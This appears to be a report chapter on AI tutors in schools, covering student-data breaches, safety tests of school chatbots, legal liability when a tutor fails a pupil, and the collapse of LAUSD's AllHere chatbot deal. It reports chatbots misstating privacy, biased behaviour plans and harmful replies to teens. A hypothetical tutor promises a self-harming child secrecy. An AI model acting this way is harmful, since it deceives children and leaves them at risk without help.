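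The fullest timeline of the PowerSchool breach comes from the plaintiffs in a federal lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant Bain Capital's Motion* (2026) accepted their account as true only for that preliminary ruling. According to the plaintiffs, a criminal group called ShinyHunters got in on 20 December 2024 with credentials stolen from an employee of Movate, a PowerSchool contractor. PowerSchool discovered the breach on 28 December and told its customers ten days later, on 7 January 2025. The union standard now allows vendors 72 hours.

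The stolen records included Social Security numbers, medical information, disability records and custody details. The order puts the number of people affected at about 50 million, while The Record's *Texas sues PowerSchool for breach exposing the data of students and teachers* gives 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers at about 6,500 school customers.

In the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, student records went back to 1995, and the hackers took 244,917 health insurance numbers. The province's privacy commissioner concluded that the education department had no authority to collect or keep those numbers (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner, *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001*, 2026).

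#### Who told the families

PowerSchool notified its customers, so school systems had to do much of the work of explaining the breach to families. Langreo and Prothero (2025) report in *PowerSchool Paid a Hacker's Ransom. Now Cyber Criminals Are Threatening Schools* that North Carolina's education department gave its districts template messages and spreadsheets of the stolen information. Doug Levin, who runs a school cybersecurity nonprofit, told K-12 Dive that schools had no way to reach some former pupils whose records were decades old.

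PowerSchool also paid a ransom in return for the hacker's promise to delete the data, and received a video of the supposed deletion. In May 2025 extortionists contacted school systems directly, and PowerSchool said the samples they sent matched the stolen data. Toronto's school board had to write to parents again, as The Record's *Toronto school district says data not deleted after ransom was paid* reports.

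#### Who was held responsible

Students, teachers and school districts sued PowerSchool, Movate and Bain Capital, the investment firm that had bought a majority of PowerSchool in October 2024. The plaintiffs allege that Bain weakened security by moving the work to cheaper contractors abroad. Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) reported that the judge allowed negligence claims against Movate to proceed in March 2026. He also let the districts' claims for breach of contract go forward, and the parties are now exchanging evidence, according to *PowerSchool Holdings, Inc*., a page by their law firm, Kessler Topaz. Texas has sued separately on behalf of more than 800,000 residents (Texas Attorney General, *Plaintiff's Original Petition*). No court has yet ruled on whether PowerSchool broke its promises.

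The rulings on Movate matter for AI tutors because districts seldom have a contract with the model provider, and a negligence claim does not need one. If the claims against Movate succeed, a model provider that lost pupils' conversations could face similar claims.

Canadian regulators acted sooner, but they mainly faulted the schools. The Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners found that education bodies had left privacy terms out of their contracts, had not monitored PowerSchool's security and had let its support staff keep remote access longer than necessary, according to *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach* (2025), from Alberta's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner. The federal privacy commissioner ended a separate investigation of the breach after PowerSchool promised better security and an independent assessment,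 CP24's *GTA school boards did not have reasonable measures* (2025) reports.

North Carolina officials, by contrast, said neither the state nor its districts could have prevented the PowerSchool data theft. The Canadian findings about remote access suggest otherwise, at least for schools that could have switched it off. Still, it seems harsh to blame a small school board for failing to supervise a company as large as PowerSchool. Newfoundland's commissioner found that the contract had weaknesses, but that the main problem was PowerSchool's failure to do what it had already promised. The department had no way to check whether it was doing so. Levin said PowerSchool had conducted security audits before the breach, so a certificate on file would have falsely reassured a district.

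#### What anyone got back

Matthew Lane, a Massachusetts college student, pleaded guilty to hacking PowerSchool. In October 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14.08 million in restitution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025). He had forfeited about $161,000, just over 1% of that sum, according to SC Media's *PowerSchool hacker jailed for four years*. The restitution is close to the more than $14 million that the hack cost PowerSchool, as reported in The Record's *PowerSchool hacker sentenced to 4 years in prison*, so most of any money he pays will probably go to the company.

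Families could get two years of free identity protection. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice, people had to enrol by 31 July 2025, and the credit monitoring included was only for adult students and staff. A pupil who was eight at the time of the theft will still have the same Social Security number as an adult, long after the two years end. A theft of chat logs would be worse in one respect, because no monitoring service can warn a pupil that someone is reading what she wrote about her family.

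### Penalties in 2025 and 2026

The FTC brought its own case against Illuminate in December 2025. It alleged that a hacker had used the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier to reach the records of 10.1 million students. The FTC also alleged that a contractor had warned Illuminate of security weaknesses almost two years before the breach, and that the company waited nearly two years to tell some districts, which together had more than 380,000 students.

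The FTC announced that its final order of June 2026 requires Illuminate to delete data it does not reasonably need and follow a published schedule for deleting the rest. These duties would have limited the damage in both breaches. The order carries no fine for the original failures, so the $5.1 million that three states obtained is the only penalty from these cases so far. Illuminate would pay up to $51,744 for each later violation.

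The Naviance defendants agreed in February 2026 to pay $17.25 million, subject to court approval. With over 10 million people eligible, that is about $1.70 each before legal fees, though those who file claims will get more if most people do not. The other terms may be worth more to pupils. *Q.J. v. PowerSchool Holdings LLC, et al*, on the PowerSchool Naviance settlement website, lists a requirement that Heap delete the data. Chicago's school board must also require vendors that handle pupils' data to declare every year, under penalty of perjury, that after a diligent investigation they reasonably believe they comply with their contracts. Other districts could copy that clause at no cost, and it would make vendors' managers think harder before signing.

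These cases have not stopped the breaches. In May 2026 hackers defaced the login page of Canvas and threatened to leak data on 275 million students and staff at nearly 9,000 institutions, Krebs on Security (2026) reported. Instructure, which owns Canvas, paid them an undisclosed ransom on behalf of all its affected customers, according to *Canvas (Instructure) Pays Ransom to ShinyHunters* (Lawyer, Copeland and colleagues, 2026). PowerSchool's customers had learned a year earlier that such a payment guarantees little. *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach* (Blume, Khouri and Kaleem, 2026) describes a theft in October 2026 from ETS, which manages testing services for California's public schools.

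## Who answers when an AI tutor harms a pupil?

When an AI tutor harms a pupil, the vendor is usually the party that could most easily have prevented it, but the family may struggle to make the vendor pay. Many American school districts are immune from negligence claims, and courts are still deciding whether a chatbot counts as a product. No court appears to have ruled yet on an injury from an AI tutor sold to schools, so the likely answers have to be inferred from older cases about schools and recent lawsuits over general chatbots.

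### Safety tests of school products

Few published safety tests cover products made for schools. Most of those that do give a description or a rating, so a district can't learn from them how often a product fails.

In the most detailed test of a pupil chatbot, reported in *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech*, Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone (2025) posed as UK pupils using MagicSchool in February and July 2025. When one "pupil" expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot gave only American emergency contacts. In a later test it refused to engage until the tester had prompted it several times, and it gave UK numbers only after a correction. Teachers got no alert about the suicidal message and would have had to find it by looking through summaries. The chatbot also told one tester that conversations were private, although schools can read them.

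These were walkthroughs, so they show that the failures happened but not how often. MagicSchool now describes stronger safeguards in *Student companionship and responsible AI in schools*. It says it has updated its pupil tools worldwide and uses automated checks and human review to spot "boundary drift". A British school would still have to test whether the helpline fault is gone.

Common Sense Media (2025) tested a different kind of product, the assistants that help teachers plan lessons and draft documents, and rated the category "Moderate Risk". The products included Khanmigo's teacher assistant, MagicSchool, Curipod and Gemini in Google Classroom. The testers asked for plans to manage the behaviour of struggling pupils and varied the names. Pupils with Black-coded names got more punitive plans than pupils with white-coded names, according to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial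 bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025). The companies said they could not recreate the findings, according to Privacy International's item of the same title. A teacher would be unlikely to notice this bias, because any single plan can look reasonable and the pattern appears only across many names.

Education Week (2026) reported that researchers used test accounts to check whether mental health apps recognised warning signs and directed users to professional care. Two apps designed for schools, Sonar and Alongside, scored much better than the rest. Both keep people involved, and Sonar's pupils text a human coach. The technology behind all the apps is similar, so the staff probably explain much of the difference.

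The closest estimate of a failure rate comes from the Eedi maths trial, which found no harmful messages among LearnLM's 3,617 drafts. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,200, at 95% confidence. The pupils were also asking about maths under human supervision, so the result is weak evidence of how a tutor would respond to a child who confides in it at night.

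In England, the EDDS Institute audited ten widely used education platforms between September and December 2025. Several could not produce evidence that they met basic requirements such as security testing or safeguarding controls. The Institute kept the vendors anonymous, so a school cannot find out whether it uses one of them.

### Why results from general chatbots don't transfer

General chatbots have done much worse in tests. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as three 13-year-olds and sent ChatGPT prewritten prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. Education Week (2025) reported that more than half of about 1,200 replies were harmful. This figure does not apply to a school tutor, even one built on the same company's model, because the tutor has its own instructions and filters.

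Google's AI search is harder to classify, because Google built it for everyone but pupils reach it on school laptops. Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 test interactions and rated the search an "unacceptable risk" to children, according to PBS News' *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* (2026). Google told Education Week (2026) that it could not replicate many of the results and that it got better answers in its own tests.

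Researchers are also building tests for models used in teaching. *EduZone* (2026) covers requests from pupils and teachers, such as leaking an exam or changing a grade without good reason. *SafeTutors* (2026) found that models that look safe in single replies can fail over a long tutoring conversation. Both test models rather than finished products, but the *SafeTutors* finding is a good reason to simulate a disclosure late in a conversation as well as at the start. England's Department for Education expects filtering to work throughout a conversation.

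### A disclosure four days after an update

Suppose a district uses an AI tutor that alerts the school counsellor when a pupil mentions self-harm. The alert depends on a hidden tag that the model adds to its reply. The vendor then moves the tutor to a new model without telling the district, and the new model leaves out the tag, so the counsellor gets no alert.

The following Tuesday evening, a 12-year-old doing her fractions homework types that she has been hurting herself and doesn't want anyone to know. The tutor's old version would have urged her to tell an adult she trusts, given her a helpline number and alerted the counsellor. The new one replies with sympathy, promises to keep her secret and goes back to fractions. Nobody at school hears about it, and nine days later she is in hospital.

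| Party | Could it have known? | Could it have prevented the harm? | Can the family make it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Only by reading every conversation | Hardly | Almost never |
| School | Only if it ran a test at the right time | By testing alerts often | Depends on the state or country |
| Education authority | Only if the vendor gave notice | By requiring notice and tests in the contract | Depends on the state or country |
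| Vendor | Yes, before the update | Yes, cheaply | Probably the best target |
| Model provider | It knew how its model handled such messages, but not about the tag | It could have made the reply better, but not sent the alert | Possible, but courts have barely tested it |

The teacher could in principle have opened the log on Wednesday morning. But if a teacher has 150 pupils who each have two conversations a week, reading all 300 would take ten hours at two minutes each, and a court is unlikely to expect that.

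The school could have tested the tutor each month with a staged disclosure, but a monthly test would have had only about a one-in-eight chance of falling in the four days between the update and her message. The authority approved the purchase and could have required notice of updates, which would have allowed the school to test the new version before pupils used it.

The vendor was in a much better position to catch the fault. It chose the date of the change, and because its alert failed every time, a few test messages before release would have exposed the problem. The model provider could not have known that the alert relied on the tag. It was responsible for how its model answers a child who mentions self-harm, although the vendor's instructions also shaped the reply.

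### The school's duty of care

The family's most obvious claim is negligence. They must show that someone owed the girl a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused her injury.

Schools owe their pupils a duty of care, but its extent depends largely on what staff knew. In 1991 Maryland's highest court considered the death of a 13-year-old girl whose friends had told school counsellors that she was talking about suicide. The court held that counsellors who learn of a pupil's suicidal intent must use reasonable means to try to prevent the suicide, which can include warning a parent. In the tutor case, nobody at the school knew anything was wrong. The family could make the reasonable but untested argument that the school had handed the job of watching pupils to software and should bear the consequences when the software failed.

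A school whose staff ignored an alert would be in nearly the same position as the Maryland counsellors. This gives schools an incentive to avoid alerts, because a school that receives them has more to answer for than one that receives none. SchoolAI's *Student safety* advertises real-time notifications, with the district deciding who receives them, how and when. The feature is useful, but it makes the district responsible for choosing someone who will read a message at 9 p.m. A school shouldn't turn alerts off to protect itself. In England, where the government expects pupil products to raise such alerts, choosing to do without them could itself count as a failure of care.

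English law may make schools liable in more cases than American law does. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court ruled on the case of a 10-year-old who suffered a severe brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. It held that a school can be liable for a contractor's negligence in a task that the school has undertaken to perform for its pupils. Teaching maths in lesson time is such a task, so a negligent update by a vendor might make the school liable even if staff did everything right. It is less clear whether evening homework counts. The school's insurer, or the government scheme that many schools use instead, would normally pay any damages.

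Causation is the hardest part everywhere. The girl was already hurting herself, so the family would have to show that an alert on Tuesday would probably have brought help in time. That is plausible because nine days passed before she went to hospital. If she had gone an hour after typing the message, the claim would be very weak. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a University of Minnesota law journal article, predicts that negligence claims over chatbots will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

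### Immunity of American public schools

As public bodies, American school districts are immune from many lawsuits under rules that differ by state, so even a family with a strong negligence case may be unable to collect. Texas, with narrow exceptions, allows negligence claims against school districts only for injuries involving motor vehicles. A North Carolina school board is immune except to the extent that it has bought insurance. California lets people sue districts over their employees' negligence, but a family normally has only six months to file the formal claim required before a lawsuit.

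A 2001 federal law also shields teachers from most claims of ordinary negligence at work, and many states add further protection. Constitutional claims avoid these state rules, but they require conduct much worse than carelessness, and federal courts have mostly held that school attendance does not create a constitutional duty to protect pupils from harm by others.

The family in the example could therefore lose against the district in Texas and win in California on the same facts. If the district is immune, the family may never collect the district's share of the damages, since many states make each remaining defendant pay only its own share.

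### Indemnities and liability caps

An indemnity and a liability cap divide losses between the district and the vendor. They don't limit what the girl can claim from the vendor, because she didn't sign the contract. The vendor may argue that she accepted its terms by clicking a button, but a 12-year-old can usually disown such an agreement.

Software contracts often cap the vendor's total liability at one year's fees. If a court ordered a district to pay a pupil's family $1 million, and the contract capped the vendor's indemnity at $117,490, Garden Grove's yearly bill, the district would have to pay the remaining $882,510. Under a free agreement like Broward County's, a cap based on fees would be zero.

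Districts should therefore ask vendors to exclude claims of injury to a pupil from the cap, or to accept a separate, higher cap for them, backed by insurance. They should also check that the vendor's policy covers what its chatbot writes. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a clause that makes vendors liable for data breaches caused by their negligence. That clause would not help here, because the girl's data stayed safe.

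### Discrimination and disability law

A different set of laws applies when a tool treats some pupils worse than others. The Federation warns that AI used for discipline, monitoring or eligibility decisions may raise issues under Title VI (race), Title IX (sex), Section 504 (disability) and the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA).

Suppose a teacher uses an AI assistant to draft a behaviour plan, and the plan is harsher because the pupil has a Black-coded name. The teacher doesn't know the tool is biased. A 2001 Supreme Court decision requires families suing under Title VI to prove intentional discrimination, so the family would probably lose unless the district had seen evidence of bias and kept using the tool. The family can also complain to the Education Department's civil rights office.

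Disability law gives families a better chance because schools must provide suitable support. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that pupils bringing disability discrimination claims over their education do not have to prove that the school acted in bad faith. But in 2022 the court ruled that people cannot recover damages for emotional distress under Section 504 and several other federal laws that bind recipients of federal money. Under the IDEA, the usual remedy is extra teaching or services. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to generate special education plans with these tools, since the plans draw on information from many sources over a long time.

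England's Equality Act prohibits indirect discrimination, so a family need not prove that anyone meant to treat their child worse. Disability claims against schools go to a tribunal that can order an apology or a change of policy but cannot award money.

### Chatbots in court

Unlike negligence, strict product liability lets an injured person win by showing that the product was defective, even if the maker took care. It is unsettled whether this applies to chatbots, because American courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should extend the doctrine to the features of social media platforms.

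The leading case concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a companion app. His mother sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including strict liability and negligence, according to the National Law Review. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to accept that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She allowed a claim that Google had supplied a component of the product, which matters for any company whose model runs inside another company's tutor.

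The decision has limited weight because it only allowed the case to continue. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits, so no jury or appeal court tested the judge's reasoning.

The cases against OpenAI may go further. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died, allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods of suicide. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California grouped lawsuits filed in different counties into one proceeding (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), a firm that represents plaintiffs, announced three more, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

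One of the grouped cases closely resembles the tutor example. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the family of Zane Shamblin, 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. Blaming an update may help a family's case. In many states, anyone claiming that a product's design was defective must show that a safer design was feasible, and the previous version could be that design. The girl's family could show that the old tutor would have sent the alert, provided the vendor had kept its records.

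Companies can also lose in court without a ruling on what counts as a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law, but it has not passed.

### What changes when the chatbot belongs to a school

BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) describes the first known case accusing Google of negligence over AI on Chromebooks, the low-cost laptops that many schools issue. The parents of a 13-year-old in North Carolina allege that she fell into a severe psychological crisis within months of using Google's AI search on her school laptop. Her school had blocked Gemini and ChatGPT, but pupils could still use Google Search, which includes AI tools.

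On 17 March the school's monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral", and the school told Emma's parents, who intervened. Google says its AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and that it is reviewing the claims. The family's lawyers reply that Emma could keep going back to AI Mode. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes the case as a product liability lawsuit and reports that it has moved to federal court in California.

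A court might distinguish the school from the technology company because the school's monitoring worked and it acted on the warning. A family could still ask why the school had blocked two chatbots but left another way to reach one. The coverage names only Google as a defendant, which is unsurprising given North Carolina's immunity rule.

School cases differ from the Character.AI and ChatGPT cases in other ways. A pupil who must use a tutor for homework did not choose the risk, so the vendor can hardly blame her for using it. The vendor has also sold the product as suitable for children and may have promised alerts, and a broken promise is easier to prove than a defect in a chatbot's personality. The school should also have logs. But a tutor that discusses fractions for twenty minutes is less likely to create the deep attachment that families describe with companion apps, so a family may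 find it harder to blame the tutor for a child's illness. A tutor is more likely to cause harm by missing something.

ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) reported that parents from eight states sued Google in a Texas federal court on 1 December, seeking no damages but asking for an order to remove Gemini from its education products. Claims Journal's *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (2026) reported that the parents would accept, as an alternative, an order letting schools and parents control whether pupils interact with AI. Unlike damages, either order could protect pupils before anyone is hurt.

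### The European Union's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An older AI tutor could probably come under it too if the vendor later made a substantial modification, and moving to a new model might count.

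If the girl lived in an EU country, her family could sue the vendor as the manufacturer without proving carelessness. They would have to prove that the tutor was defective and that the defect injured her, and the directive counts medically recognised psychological harm as an injury. Even if the tutor was safe when it first went on sale, the vendor would be liable for defects caused by later updates under its control. No contract can exclude or cap this liability. The family could also sue the model provider if the model was defective. If both companies were liable, the family could recover the full amount from either.

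The directive also makes a claim easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

A vendor might still argue that the tutor's promise of secrecy was only information. The directive does not treat information as a product, and in 2021 the EU's top court held that dangerously wrong advice in a health column did not make the newspaper defective. The argument seems weaker for a tutor, whose design produces the reply, but no court has decided the question. The missing alert is much easier to describe as a defect. This fits the Florida judge's distinction between design and ideas, and suggests that families everywhere should centre their case on the alert.

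The EU's product liability directive will not help a pupil who gets a wrong mark, because it does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. Schools are not manufacturers under it, although a teacher who rebuilds a tutor with new instructions could conceivably become one. The directive does not help British pupils. The UK's product liability law dates from 1987 and does not clearly cover online software, and the Law Commission is reviewing it.

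The EU's AI Act instead regulates products in advance. Its high-risk category covers most automated marking and probably any tutor that evaluates a pupil's answers to choose the next exercise, but a tutor that only chats may fall outside it. Vendors of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act does not entitle an injured pupil to compensation, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over negligent use of AI. Once the high-risk rules apply, though, a breach could help a family prove a defect under the directive.

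### Where should liability fall?

The case for holding the vendor responsible is that it controls the tutor's instructions, filters, alerts and timing of updates, and the school pays it for the product. In the example, it could have found the fault in an afternoon. It can also buy insurance and spread the cost over all its customers. The strongest objection is that a small vendor could not pay a large award, and the fear of one could leave schools with only Google and Microsoft to buy from. Compulsory insurance would answer much of this. Premiums might drive some vendors out, but a company that cannot get insurance for injuries its product causes to children probably shouldn't be selling it to schools.

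Supporters of making the model provider pay point out that only the provider can retrain the model, that one fault can affect every tutor built on it, and that the provider can usually afford the damages. But the provider sells a general component and may know nothing about the tag, the homework or the user's age. Component makers are normally liable for defects in the component, not for how another company uses it. That rule seems right here, so the provider should be liable for a model that encourages self-harm, and the vendor for an alert that depends on an untested tag. A provider that knowingly sells for use with children should also have to test for that use, and it can hardly claim ignorance when its own terms set conditions for products aimed at minors.

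The school has the closest relationship with the pupil. It chose the product, required her to use it and can send an adult to talk to her. A school that is immune from liability also has less reason to check what it buys. But schools cannot verify most of what vendors tell them, as the EDDS Institute argues, and they would pay damages out of money meant for teaching. Holding schools to the same standard as vendors would therefore reduce pupils' teaching because of faults their teachers could not see.

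It would be fairer to hold schools responsible for what they control, such as reading alerts, keeping contact details current and suspending a tutor after a warning. The Federation proposes that before using a high-risk system, a district should record who must respond if it causes harm. That would cost almost nothing, and a family would at least know whom to ask. Where the state gives districts immunity, it could pay for failures of this kind from a fund, so that pupils don't bear the cost of a rule meant to protect public budgets.

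## What happens when a deployment has to end early?

A school that stops using an AI product early can usually get its pupils' data back if it acts fast, but it rarely recovers money it has already paid. How much it loses depends largely on why the contract ended. In Los Angeles, the company behind a chatbot ran out of money, while in South Korea the National Assembly took away the legal status that a national AI textbook programme depended on.

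### Ways out of a multi-year contract

A school that ends a contract because the vendor broke a term can claim its losses, such as the extra cost of a replacement. If it instead uses a termination for convenience clause, which requires no proof of a breach, it normally still pays for the work done so far and gets nothing for the disruption.

A public body can also end a contract when its funding stops, because it generally cannot promise money that a future budget has not provided. SFUSD's *Stanford Contract* (2024), a services agreement with San Francisco's school district worth up to $30,000, took effect only after officials had certified that funds were available and the board had approved it in an open meeting. Many multi-year contracts repeat the funding check each year. Ending a contract this way is appropriate when the budget has really been cut, but a district that claims it lacks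 funds and then buys a competing product in the same term risks a lawsuit.

The simplest exit is to let the contract run out. San Francisco's agreement could last up to three years, but only if the district chose to extend it twice. The dates on a contract's cover can mislead because they may include optional renewals. LAUSD's *Information Technology Service and Support Agreement* (2023), which covers online courses in Los Angeles, runs from March 2023 to March 2028, but the firm commitment is only three years, followed by two one-year renewal options. A district with a contract like this should retest the product a few months before each option date.

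If the vendor becomes insolvent, the school can't control when the deployment ends. In a US bankruptcy, a clause that ends a contract because the vendor has filed for bankruptcy is usually unenforceable. The trustee running the company decides whether to keep the contract, sell it or abandon it. If the trustee abandons it, the school can claim its losses, but it is paid only after secured lenders, the costs of the bankruptcy and unpaid wages. A school with a licence may be able to keep using the software, but this is little use for an online tutor because nobody has to run the servers or fix faults. Schools therefore need a right to end the contract before the vendor files for bankruptcy, for example when the service stops or the vendor lays off most of its staff.

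### What the school has to recover or replace

| What | Where it is when the contract ends | Can the school get it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils' conversations and work | On the vendor's servers, and perhaps its model provider's | Usually, while the vendor still has staff to export it |
| Official pupil records | Mostly in the district's own systems | Yes, except for marks or notes that exist only in the product |
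| Lesson plans, quizzes and custom tutors | In the vendor's format | Teachers can copy the text, but a custom tutor may behave differently on another model |
| Staff training | In teachers' heads | General skills carry over, but knowledge of the product's menus and reports does not |
| Money already paid | Often spent | A refund from a solvent vendor if the contract provides one, and probably very little from a bankrupt one |

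Staff training is easy to overlook because it isn't on the vendor's bill. Suppose a district with 3,000 pupils pays $10 per pupil for a tutor, the price in Garden Grove, and trains 200 teachers for three hours each. At $50 an hour, the training costs $30,000, as much as a year's licences. A district that switches products has to pay for training again.

Pupils' records can be among the few valuable things a failed vendor has left. Education Week (2014) reported on the April 2014 bankruptcy filing of ConnectEDU, a college- and career-planning company whose contracts and pupil records made up a substantial part of its remaining value. Within a month, the Federal Trade Commission announced that it would seek to protect the pupils' information. By late June, another company had announced that it was acquiring key assets, so schools had about two months to find out what would happen to the data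 and to object.

Keeping records can also cost money that nobody wants to pay. Corinthian Colleges, an American for-profit chain, went bankrupt in 2015. More than a year later, the trustee for its former students was still asking the court for rules on keeping, abandoning or disposing of their records (CCI Student Creditors Trust, *Motion of Student Trust for Entry of an Order*, 2016).

### Los Angeles hires AllHere

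AllHere Education, a Boston company founded in 2016, mainly sold schools a text-messaging service meant to reduce absence. Los Angeles Unified, the city's school district, hired it to build a far more ambitious product, an online portal that would gather each pupil's grades, assignments and support services. A chatbot called Ed, drawn as a smiling sun, would talk to pupils and parents about them.

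LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails* reports that the district said no ready-made product did what it wanted and that it had run a competitive process with three candidates. Seshadri's timeline for EdSource dates the $6.2 million contract to 1 July 2023. The contract ran for two years with an option for three more, so some reports describe the deal as $6 million over five years.

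AllHere's small size should have worried the district. Its 2023 revenue was $2.4 million, according to court records described in Keierleber's *Ed tech startup behind L.A. schools’ failed $6M AI chatbot* (2024). In EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024), education technology analyst Michael Feldstein guessed that a chatbot able to draw on nearly every system in a school might cost ten times what AllHere was getting. Experts told Education Week (2024) that the district also appeared not to have clearly defined the problem it wanted to solve.

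Alberto Carvalho, the superintendent, launched the chatbot Ed on 20 March 2024 at an event with the state's governor and the city's mayor. He said it would be available immediately to 55,000 pupils in 101 schools. Keierleber and Moore (2026) reported in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* that, by later accounts, it was available only to a sample of pupils and parents at a small number of schools. Ed answered only questions it recognised and might tell pupils to ask a teacher about others.

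### The collapse in June 2024

On 14 June, less than three months after the launch, AllHere sent most of its staff home without pay. The district says it switched the chatbot off the same day. The Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024) reports an official's statement that the district had no inkling of trouble until then. The shutdown date is uncertain because the district gave no documents to The 74, the education news site that broke the story, when it asked for proof. On 20 June AllHere's chief technology officer, Toby Jackson, wrote that he had stayed on to prevent interruptions to Ed, although he may have meant the portal rather than the chatbot.

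The portal kept running without the chatbot, and users found the same information through menus and links. This was the best-handled part of the exit, and it worked because the chatbot was only one of the ways into the portal.

Keierleber (2024) reported in *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* that the district owned the chatbot, Ed, and that the contract entitled it to 2% royalties if other districts used it. But owning Ed was of little use without the people who monitored its conversations, whom AllHere had supplied. The district said it would restore the chatbot only once it had human supervision again, and there is no public sign that it has done so.

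By then the district had paid about $3 million, and it limited its loss by stopping payment on a pending invoice. Keierleber dates AllHere's bankruptcy filing to mid-August, while Keierleber and Moore date it to September. AllHere listed the $2.88 million still unpaid on the Los Angeles contract as an asset, but Jackson told the hearing that the company could not collect it because it had not met its obligations under the contract. AllHere had $18,000 in savings and $1.75 million in liabilities, so its savings would have covered about one cent of every dollar it owed, before the costs of the bankruptcy or any refund to Los Angeles.

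School officials have reportedly said that the district got what it paid for and suffered no financial harm. Keierleber and Moore found this claim hard to substantiate. The portal had some value, but in July 2024 the Los Angeles Times struggled to find anyone who had used any part of the system since its launch.

Miami-Dade, Carvalho's previous district, did worse in one respect. It had paid AllHere about $1.6 million of a three-year, $1.8 million contract when the company closed after two years, and it withheld only the final payment, according to Government Technology's *AI Company Collected $1.6M from Miami-Dade Schools Before Bankruptcy*. The chatbot had been working, and the district could no longer use it to contact its more than 3,000 users. Staff had to remove the chat option from the district's app and throw away the leaflets advertising it. The district then barred AllHere from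 bidding for its contracts for three years, which probably had little effect because the company was in liquidation.

### The whistleblower's claims about pupils' data

Chris Whiteley, a senior software engineer whom AllHere laid off in April 2024, said he had warned the district, its inspector general and state officials that Ed mishandled pupils' data, and that none of them replied. According to *Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024), he said the software attached pupils' personal information to every request, even when it was irrelevant, so if a mother of ten asked about one son's timetable, the system processed data about all ten children. He also said that other companies received and logged this information, and that seven out of eight requests went to servers abroad, in countries such as Japan, Sweden and Canada.

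The claims have some support. Whiteley gave The 74 source code that showed a Microsoft AI service processing requests on foreign servers, and typing "Hello" returned a pupil's grades and progress towards graduation. But this evidence comes from one former employee, and AllHere did not respond to reporters.

The district replied that AllHere could not store pupils' data outside the United States without written consent. Whiteley's complaint was mostly about processing data abroad, which a company can do without storing the data there. A district official said the conduct Whiteley described would violate the contract. A clause that names both storage and processing would leave less room for argument.

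The inspector general's staff interviewed Whiteley on 2 July 2024, the day after The 74 published his account. The inspector general's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 do not mention AllHere. Nobody has publicly confirmed or refuted his claims. The district said it had found no connection between AllHere and a separate theft of data from Snowflake, a cloud storage company.

### Charges, searches and a resignation

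In November 2024 federal prosecutors in New York charged Joanna Smith-Griffin, AllHere's founder, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) alleges that she inflated the company's finances to obtain millions of dollars from investors. The schools are not among the alleged victims. She pleaded not guilty that December. The court postponed conferences three times in 2025 so the two sides could discuss a possible resolution, and as of March 2026 the case file recorded no further developments.

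The inquiry reached the district on 25 February 2026, when FBI agents searched Carvalho's home and office and the Florida home of Debra Kerr, an education technology saleswoman and longtime associate of his. Winton and Blume report in *FBI scrutiny of Superintendent Carvalho, LA Unified School District began with tip*, citing unnamed sources, that the inquiry began more than a year earlier with a referral from the New York prosecutors. The board put Carvalho on paid leave two days after the searches.

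Kerr says AllHere owes her a $630,000 commission for helping to win the Los Angeles contract. Jackson told the bankruptcy hearing that he had no invoices to support the debt. Keierleber and Moore obtained a calendar invitation from Kerr for an "AllHere Meeting" with senior district staff in January 2023, five months before the board voted on the contract. They could not confirm that the meeting took place. Carvalho has said he had no part in choosing AllHere and did nothing wrong.

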